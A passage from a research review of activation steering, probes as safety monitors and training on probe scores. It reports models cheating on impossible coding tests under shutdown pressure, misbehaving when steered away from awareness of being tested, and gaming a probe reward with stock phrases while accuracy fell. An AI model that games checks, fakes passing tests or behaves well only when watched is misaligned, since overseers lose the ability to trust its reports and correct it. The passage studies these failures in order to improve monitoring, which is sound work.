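A model with a limited context window can receive only finitely many prompts, so its natural activations are isolated points in a continuous space. The proof considers the squared distance between any steered activation and the activation from any other prompt. This distance is a real-analytic function of the model's parameters, which means it is zero either everywhere or almost nowhere. Mishra and colleagues show that it isn't zero everywhere, so a model with randomly chosen starting parameters has zero probability of an exact match. Earlier work implies that ordinary training doesn't change this. The result covers steering vectors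 that are random or computed as differences in means. If someone chooses a vector to force a match at one token, the match almost surely breaks at the next.

An exact match is a very strict standard. A random number between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being a ten-digit decimal, but there is always a ten-digit decimal within a ten-billionth of it. In the same way, the theorem applies to a random push of any size, including one too small to affect the output. Similar reasoning suggests that points on a fitted curve are also unreachable, since they are built from averages. The theorem therefore does not distinguish gentle interventions from violent ones. Mishra and colleagues leave for future work how close prompts can get, and the proof does not cover rounding in real computers.

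Their experiments do measure distance, but on a small scale, with three models of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, two steering vectors and ten prompts per vector. For each steered activation, they tried every token in the vocabulary, one position at a time. This method recovered the original prompt from natural activations but failed at the first token for every steered one, and the closest match was usually the original prompt. The search only considers prompts of the same length, and at the first position no earlier text can shift the activation.

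They also tried longer prompts with up to 64 examples of the steered behaviour. With enough examples, the model behaved similarly to the steered model, but its activations were farther from the steered ones than they were with no examples. This suggests that prompting and steering work differently. It's hard to be sure, because a long prompt changes activations in many ways unrelated to the behaviour, and the total distance includes all of them.

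If adding a vector makes a model behave badly, the later layers can produce that behaviour from some activation, but ordinary inputs may not lead to it. For example, steering raised the unknown-entity feature in Gemma to several times its highest natural value, while changes within the natural range had little effect.

### Natural activations and the wrong mechanism

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common kinds of intervention all move activations away from their natural distribution. For example, combining parts of two natural activations can produce an unnatural one. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are in the disc, but combining the first entry of (1, 0) with the second entry of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside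 it.

Whether that is a problem depends on what the researcher wants to claim. Grant and colleagues call a deviation harmless if it doesn't affect what later layers compute. They call it pernicious if it activates a pathway the model doesn't normally use, because the intervention can then produce the expected answer through the wrong mechanism.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distance from natural activations reveals which case applies. They planted hidden pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every normal test prompt, and the researchers could switch them off to see which interventions depended on them. They ran about 1.4 million interventions on two tasks: choosing between "is" and "are", and choosing between "he" and "she".

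Some interventions produced the intended answer through a planted pathway rather than the model's normal mechanism. Distance to the nearest natural activation was a poor way to identify them, with an AUROC of at most 0.62 on either task. On the pronoun task, the AUROC was between 0.21 and 0.46, so these interventions tended to be closer to natural activations than the others. Staying near a measured curve therefore doesn't guarantee that the model is using its normal mechanism.

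In a better check, Liu and Chen restricted each later neuron to the range it covers in normal runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. The check had an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range, but it was much less reliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

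In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on out-of-range neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on the "is"/"are" task, but only when the researchers trained the intervention without letting it use the directions the model normally uses. Ordinary interventions may therefore be less misleading than they could be in theory, although the check would miss unusual combinations of neurons that are each within range.

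### Unnatural activations as a means of control

An engineer who only wants to control a model's behaviour needs the intervention to change it as intended, across the full range of inputs and without side effects. The steered activation doesn't have to be one that a prompt could produce, because if the vector is part of the deployed system, the model will run in that state anyway. Erasing the refusal direction, for example, works as an intervention regardless of how refusal normally arises.

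Unnatural activations do tend to cause one side effect, which is garbled text. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, addressed this by training a diffusion model, the kind of network often used to generate images, on a billion activations from ordinary web text. After steering, they mix the activation with an equal weight of random noise:

noisy activation = 0.5 × steered activation + 0.5 × noise

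The diffusion model then removes the noise in 20 steps. Because it was trained on natural activations, it tends to make the result more natural, while the half that survives the noise preserves much of the steering.

In Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, this produced more fluent text at the same steering strength. The improvement held for positive sentiment, 500 features from a sparse autoencoder and three character traits. In the sentiment tests, it was largest when the added vector was longer than the activation. Very strong steering still made the text much less fluent. In the researchers' examples for one trait, both methods scored only 34 out of 100 for fluency.

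The diffusion model's success is some of the best evidence that staying near natural activations helps with open-ended behaviour. But the diffusion model learns what activations look like in general, not the shape of any particular concept, so this result doesn't show that character traits lie on curves.

### From weekdays to personas and honesty

The closest test of curved steering on open-ended behaviour uses personas, such as a pediatrician who avoids conflict. In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) gave about 2,000 personas to three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and averaged the activations for each persona over 40 questions. They connected each persona to its nearest neighbours, found the shortest route through this network from one persona to another, and smoothed it into a curve. Then they steered the models towards points along the curve.

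Llama-3.1-8B's replies scored 0.72 for coherence with curved steering and 0.58 with straight steering on the quarter of pairs where the route differed most from a straight line. Coherence here means how similar a steered model's replies are to one another, so repetitive answers would also score well. Human raters gave curved steering 3.82 out of 5 for naturalness and straight steering 3.41. The two methods performed about equally well on pairs where the route was nearly straight.

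These results fit the idea that personas lie on a curved surface, but much of the benefit may simply come from staying near personas the model can express well, as with the diffusion model. Moving from persona to persona without any smoothing already raised coherence to 0.67. The route would also bend in a flat space. The researchers estimate that the personas vary in roughly 15 to 23 dimensions, and with only 2,000 points in such a space, neighbours are too far apart for a route that passes from one to the next to be straight.

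Honesty is harder still to steer in this way. Weekdays have a known order, each has many example questions, and the answer appears in a single token. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that more abstract behaviours, such as refusal or flattery, affect whole replies, and that it is unclear whether they have a comparable geometry. What counts as honest also depends on the question. *MetaSteer* (September 2026) makes the general point that no single vector can suit every context if a concept's representation varies with the input, so it learns a push that depends on the context.

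Another obstacle is that researchers usually collect only honest and dishonest examples, which gives them two averages. The smoothest curve through two points is a straight line, so curved steering would be the same as steering with the difference in means. To find a curve, they would need examples of intermediate states, such as answers that are technically true but misleading, and a reason to put them in a particular order. The ratings of how unsure an answer sounds could order examples of expressed uncertainty, but a model can sound appropriately unsure and still be dishonest.

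## Safety monitors, causal checks and training on a probe's score

The gap between measuring and intervening matters to developers who want to use probes to watch for unsafe behaviour such as cheating. They need to know whether they can trust a probe as an alarm when its direction doesn't control the behaviour, and whether they can train a model to score well on the probe.

### An erasure test for monitors

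Researchers usually validate a direction by checking that it detects the behaviour, then steering along it to see whether the behaviour changes. In a 2026 forum post, an independent researcher argued that this is too weak, because a strong push can change behaviour even along a direction the model doesn't normally use. Steering tests whether the direction is sufficient to change the behaviour. To test whether it is also necessary, the researcher proposed erasing the direction at every token and checking that the behaviour becomes rarer.

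The researcher tried this on refusal and flattery in four families of models. Every direction could steer the behaviour, but erasing the direction often did not reduce the behaviour. The table gives the main results.

| Model and behaviour | Erasing the difference in means | Erasing the probe's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, refusal | Worked | Worked |
| Gemma 2, refusal | Failed (refusals rose by 3 points) | Worked |
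| Llama 3, flattery | Worked | Failed |
| Mistral 7B, refusal | Failed | Failed in three of four saved versions |

The post states that every direction had an AUROC of at least 0.91, but it also gives 0.49 for the difference-in-means direction in Mistral. If the lower figure is right, that direction neither detected nor controlled refusal, so it isn't an example of detection without control.

The researcher's explanation is that a difference in means can include a confound. Suppose the first entry of an activation makes a model refuse, and the second records how formal the request is. Harmless requests all have the activation (0, 0), while half of the harmful ones have (1, 0) and half have (1, 6). The difference in means is (1, 3), which is mostly formality. Erasing that direction moves the informal harmful request to (0.9, −0.3) and the formal one to (−0.9, 0.3), so the model would still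 refuse the informal request but not the formal one.

The remedy is to find the axis along which activations vary most within each group, remove it, and recompute the difference in means. In the example, that axis is formality, and the new difference is (1, 0). Erasing this direction stops both refusals. With the same correction in Gemma 2, refusals fell by 17 points instead of rising by 3.

A confound is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Erasing a difference in means makes the two groups' averages equal at that layer, including along the direction that affects the behaviour, so it should usually weaken the behaviour. When it has no effect, later parts of the network may be restoring the signal, as the researcher acknowledges.

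The full procedure uses the original direction if its cosine similarity with the corrected one is at least 0.80, and the corrected direction otherwise. It then erases the chosen direction and accepts it only if this makes the behaviour rarer by more than chance would explain. Across 22 test cells, the procedure found a working direction in all 17 where one existed and raised an alarm in the other five.

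That record is less impressive than it looks, because the procedure's last step is the erasure test itself, so it could hardly accept a direction that fails the test. The cosine only helps to choose between two directions, and the researcher set the 0.80 threshold on the same 22 cells. An alarm may also mean only that the test was too small. With 100 prompts in each condition and a behaviour that occurs about half the time, the margin of error is about 14 points, so the test would often miss a real 10-point reduction. Also erasing random directions, as Elazar and colleagues did with BERT, would show how much of an apparent success is due to general damage.

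### A probe that predicts cheating

A second independent researcher reported a similar gap in Gemma 2-2B, also in a forum post. Nobody had trained the model to cheat. In the prompts, the model was on its last attempt at an impossible coding test, would be shut down if it failed, and could fake a pass, for example by changing a setting. Without steering, it cheated this way in 26% of 50 runs.

The researcher trained probes on activations from the model's replies, and one of these probes predicted whether a reply cheated. Subtracting the probes' directions from the activations at every token did not reliably reduce cheating. Each of the six tests had 30 to 50 runs, and two other language models judged the replies. In five tests, the cheating rate changed by no more than 10 percentage points according to either judge. In the sixth, one judge's labels showed a 30-point drop that the other's did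 not.

These tests are small, with a margin of error of 20 to 25 points each, and the judges agreed only moderately on which replies cheated. The results are evidence against a large, consistent effect, but suppression could still have had a moderate effect in some scenarios.

A direction from another source did change the cheating rate. The researcher wrote 100 pairs of stories about an AI agent acting with or without authorization and used the difference in mean activation as the direction. This time there were 100 runs at each strength in nine conditions. In seven of the nine, the cheating rate differed by 14 to 52 percentage points between the strongest pushes in opposite directions. In the most responsive condition, Gemma cheated in 65% of runs without steering, 20% with a push one way and 72% with a push the other way. Only one judge scored these runs.

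The researcher concludes that adding a direction works and suppressing one doesn't. The experiments can't show that the type of intervention explains the results, because the directions also came from different kinds of text. The probes were trained on replies, so they may have recognised cheating that the model had already written. The authorization direction came from stories about permission, which could be relevant to the decision itself. A fair test would try both adding and suppressing each direction.

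Another result from this study matters more for someone building a monitor. Probes trained on activations from before the reply had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90 within the conditions they were trained on, but close to 0.5 on a condition left out of training entirely. They had mostly learned to recognise the condition, so they would have made poor monitors. The researcher discovered this without intervening on the model.

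A probe that only flags cases for a person to review doesn't need a causal test, but it does need testing on situations unlike those in its training data. Engineers do need a causal test if they plan to steer the model along the probe's direction or cite the probe as evidence of why the model acted as it did. Passing a causal test might also suggest that a monitor will keep working when the wording changes, but neither post tested that.

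### Steering a model to improve a test

Interventions can also help with measurement. A safety test is less informative if the model behaves well because it detects that it is being tested. Anthropic describes steering a model away from representations of being tested, then repeating the tests, in several system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. These experiments are among the few interventions on large commercial models.

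Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes 100 prompts that tempt the model to do something unethical, such as deleting evidence. The model said it might be in a test in more than 80% of cases, and it never misbehaved. The researchers then steered against 14 vectors, one at a time. Ten were sparse autoencoder features for concepts such as fake or fictional content. The other four came from pairs of prompts, such as one describing the assistant as being tested and one describing it as having a conversation.

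Every vector made the model mention tests less often. Some also made it misbehave, in at most 8% to 9% of cases. Steering against ten random features produced no misbehaviour. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of cases without steering. Steering led to misbehaviour in at most a few of 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, and in none of those about financial crime.

The random features show that a push of that size does not by itself cause misbehaviour. They are a weaker control for the four vectors from prompt pairs, because the researchers did not match their lengths to those of the features. The researchers chose the steering strength by trial and error, looking for the largest effect that didn't seriously degrade the output, and excluded garbled replies. Even so, Anthropic acknowledges that steering may have impaired the model's reasoning in one example, where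 it deleted incriminating files without discussing the decision, which is unusual for this model.

The researchers also checked whether these representations affect behaviour without steering. They examined the replies that didn't mention being tested, out of 1,000 from an earlier version of the model. Four of the features predicted whether the model misbehaved in these replies, but only slightly better than chance. Awareness of being tested therefore probably contributes to good behaviour on these prompts, but explains little of the variation between replies.

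Anthropic used stricter controls in later system cards. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, it compared three vectors related to testing with vectors from unrelated pairs of sentences, such as a train arriving at or leaving a station. It limited the steering strength to roughly the highest level that kept garbled output negligible. In an early version of the model, steering against the test-related vectors moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mostly cooperation with misuse.

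Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) reports a less clear result. The researchers used a tenth of the earlier strength on 200 scenarios, chosen partly because the model often mentioned in them that it was being tested. Only one of the three test-related vectors clearly reduced such mentions and increased misbehaviour. It came from descriptions of an agent that behaves differently when observed, so it may represent more than recognition of a test. The unrelated control vectors had "comparable or smaller" effects on misbehaviour. If some were comparable, the increase cannot be confidently attributed to reduced awareness of testing.

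It is also hard to tell whether steering has removed a model's awareness of being tested or only its mentions of it. In Claude Opus 4.6, steering almost eliminated explicit mentions of testing in a blackmail scenario. But Anthropic still found signs of awareness in a fairly high share of replies when it used an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's activations in words. The researchers sampled 50 tokens per reply and counted the reply if any of them showed awareness. This rule can exaggerate the rate, since false alarms on 2% of tokens would flag 64% of replies.

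Measures of a model's awareness that it is being tested don't agree well. For Mythos 5, Anthropic compared a probe score, verbal descriptions of activations, and the model's own rating of how likely it was to be in a test. All three were higher for artificial scenarios than for real use, but they correlated only weakly with one another. A developer who relied on the probe alone would have judged tests based on real coding sessions to be about as realistic as the sessions themselves, although the other two measures were much higher for the tests.

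A cleaner check uses a model whose behaviour outside tests is already known. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write type hints (optional labels in Python code) more often during tests than in deployment. They then steered it with a vector built from the model as it was before this training. The steered model behaved in tests as it would in deployment. This shows the method can work, although a coding habit is much simpler than a tendency to behave well when watched.

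Changing the prompt may sometimes be enough. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that removing instructions that encourage a model to reflect on its own thinking eliminated awareness of being tested, even in capable open-weight models. This avoids the side effects of steering, but the paper also reports that awareness depended on how plausible the task was, and some dangerous situations are implausible however carefully they are described.

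A steered test therefore works better as a stress test than as an estimate of how often a model will misbehave in real use. Developers have a reason to investigate if the model starts to misbehave, but if it doesn't, the steering may have left its awareness of the test intact.

### Rewarding a model for its probe scores

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many responses, each one is scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Scoring long factual answers by checking every claim takes much more work than scoring them with a probe. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire used probe scores for this training to reduce false claims by Gemma 3 12B.

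Their system has two sets of probes. The monitoring probes find factual claims in an answer and estimate whether each is false. When they flag a claim, the model keeps, retracts or corrects it in a separate context. The reward probes then score the retraction or correction. The researchers trained all the probes on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, which searched the web to check the facts. For 300 training steps, the probe rewards cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini score every response.

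The complete system reduced false claims by 58%. Only 10 of these percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims. Another 35 came from inserting its corrections into the answer as it wrote, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The untrained model, using the same probes and inserting its own corrections, reduced false claims by roughly 30%. Much of the benefit therefore came from monitoring the model with probes rather than training it on their scores.

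The model didn't seem to learn to exploit the probes. After training, it made about as many claims per answer (63.4, compared with 63.6 before), and Gemini preferred its answers 50.9% of the time, so it hadn't just become vaguer. Its scores on most standard benchmarks barely changed. But Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final evaluation, so the evaluation could miss mistakes the probes had learned from Gemini. The researchers checked samples by hand to reduce that risk.

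Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) got a very different result in a student project at Stanford, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*. Their model, Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, had to combine a few given numbers to reach a target, such as making 62 from 97, 11 and 46 (97 − 46 + 11). A simple program checks the answer exactly. At the end of the model's reasoning, a linear probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.98 whether the answer would be correct.

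Picking the answer that the probe scored highest out of 16 attempts raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. Steering along the probe's direction, however, affected accuracy no more than steering along a random one.

When the researchers made the probe's score the entire reward, the average probe score rose from 0.45 to 0.99 over 100 training steps, while the average score from the exact checker fell from 0.57 to 0.32. On new problems, the accuracy of the model's first answer fell from 55.0% to 23.6%. In a second run, which started from a less trained version of the model, this accuracy fell from 29.0% to 7.3%.

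The second run shows how the model got high scores with wrong answers. The original probe was trained on responses in which phrases such as "let me" and "step by step" were more common when the answer was right. After the model was trained, every response was full of such phrases, whether or not the arithmetic was correct, and their correlation with correctness fell from 0.32 to 0.03. The AUROC of 0.98 held only for the responses the model wrote before training.

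Yeung and Ramaswamy also report that training made the probe's direction partly control accuracy, but the evidence is weak. After the first run, steering along the probe's direction gave an accuracy of 25.3%, compared with 17.0% for a random direction. The model's accuracy without steering was already 23.7%, so most of the difference came from the random direction lowering accuracy. With about 100 problems, the margin of error is also around 11 points.

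### Why the outcomes differed

The two projects differed in several ways that could explain their results.

| | Goodfire | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the model | 12 billion parameters | 0.5 billion parameters |
| Activations the probe scored | From the original model, frozen | From the latest saved version, reloaded each round |
| Other parts of the reward | Legibility and staying on topic | None |
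| What the probe used | Activations from across the response | The activation at one token |
| Training steps | 360 | 100 |

Freezing the model that the probe reads prevents training from changing the activations produced by a given text. Prasad and colleagues credit this choice and the other parts of the reward with preventing the model from learning to evade the probe. But the model being trained can still find text that fools the probe, as happened in the Stanford project. The same stock phrases could have fooled a frozen copy too. Goodfire's reward probes also worked about equally well on the trained model's activations, although the researchers tested this in only one training run. Freezing is a sensible precaution, but it probably isn't the main reason for the different outcomes.

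The rest of the reward is a stronger candidate, because the Stanford project tested it directly. When Yeung and Ramaswamy multiplied the probe's score by the exact checker's score, performance didn't collapse. A wrong answer gets at most 0.1 from the checker, so its reward can't exceed 0.1 even with a perfect probe score, while a correct answer with a probe score of 0.5 gets 0.5. First-answer accuracy was 61.1%, compared with 58.3% for training on the checker alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

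Goodfire's reward had no such safeguard. Rewarding legibility and relevance may discourage strange or repetitive text, but a clear, relevant and false correction could still get a high reward if the probe scored it as true. Goodfire's probes may have been harder to exploit. They used the whole response and, in the examples the researchers examined, gave most weight to names and the relations between them when a correction was good. The Stanford probe relied on a single activation, and its training data contained too few wrong answers in the style of right ones. The two projects also used different models and tasks, so only an experiment that changes one of these features at a time could show which made the difference.

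Developers can reduce the risk by taking a second measurement that isn't part of the reward. In the first Stanford run, the probe's score and the checker's score diverged after about 30 steps. Someone who watched only the probe's score would have thought the model was nearly perfect. Goodfire kept the monitoring probes' scores out of the reward, and the probes still worked after training. About 85% of the claims they flagged were false, and they caught 56% of the false claims in answers with inserted corrections.
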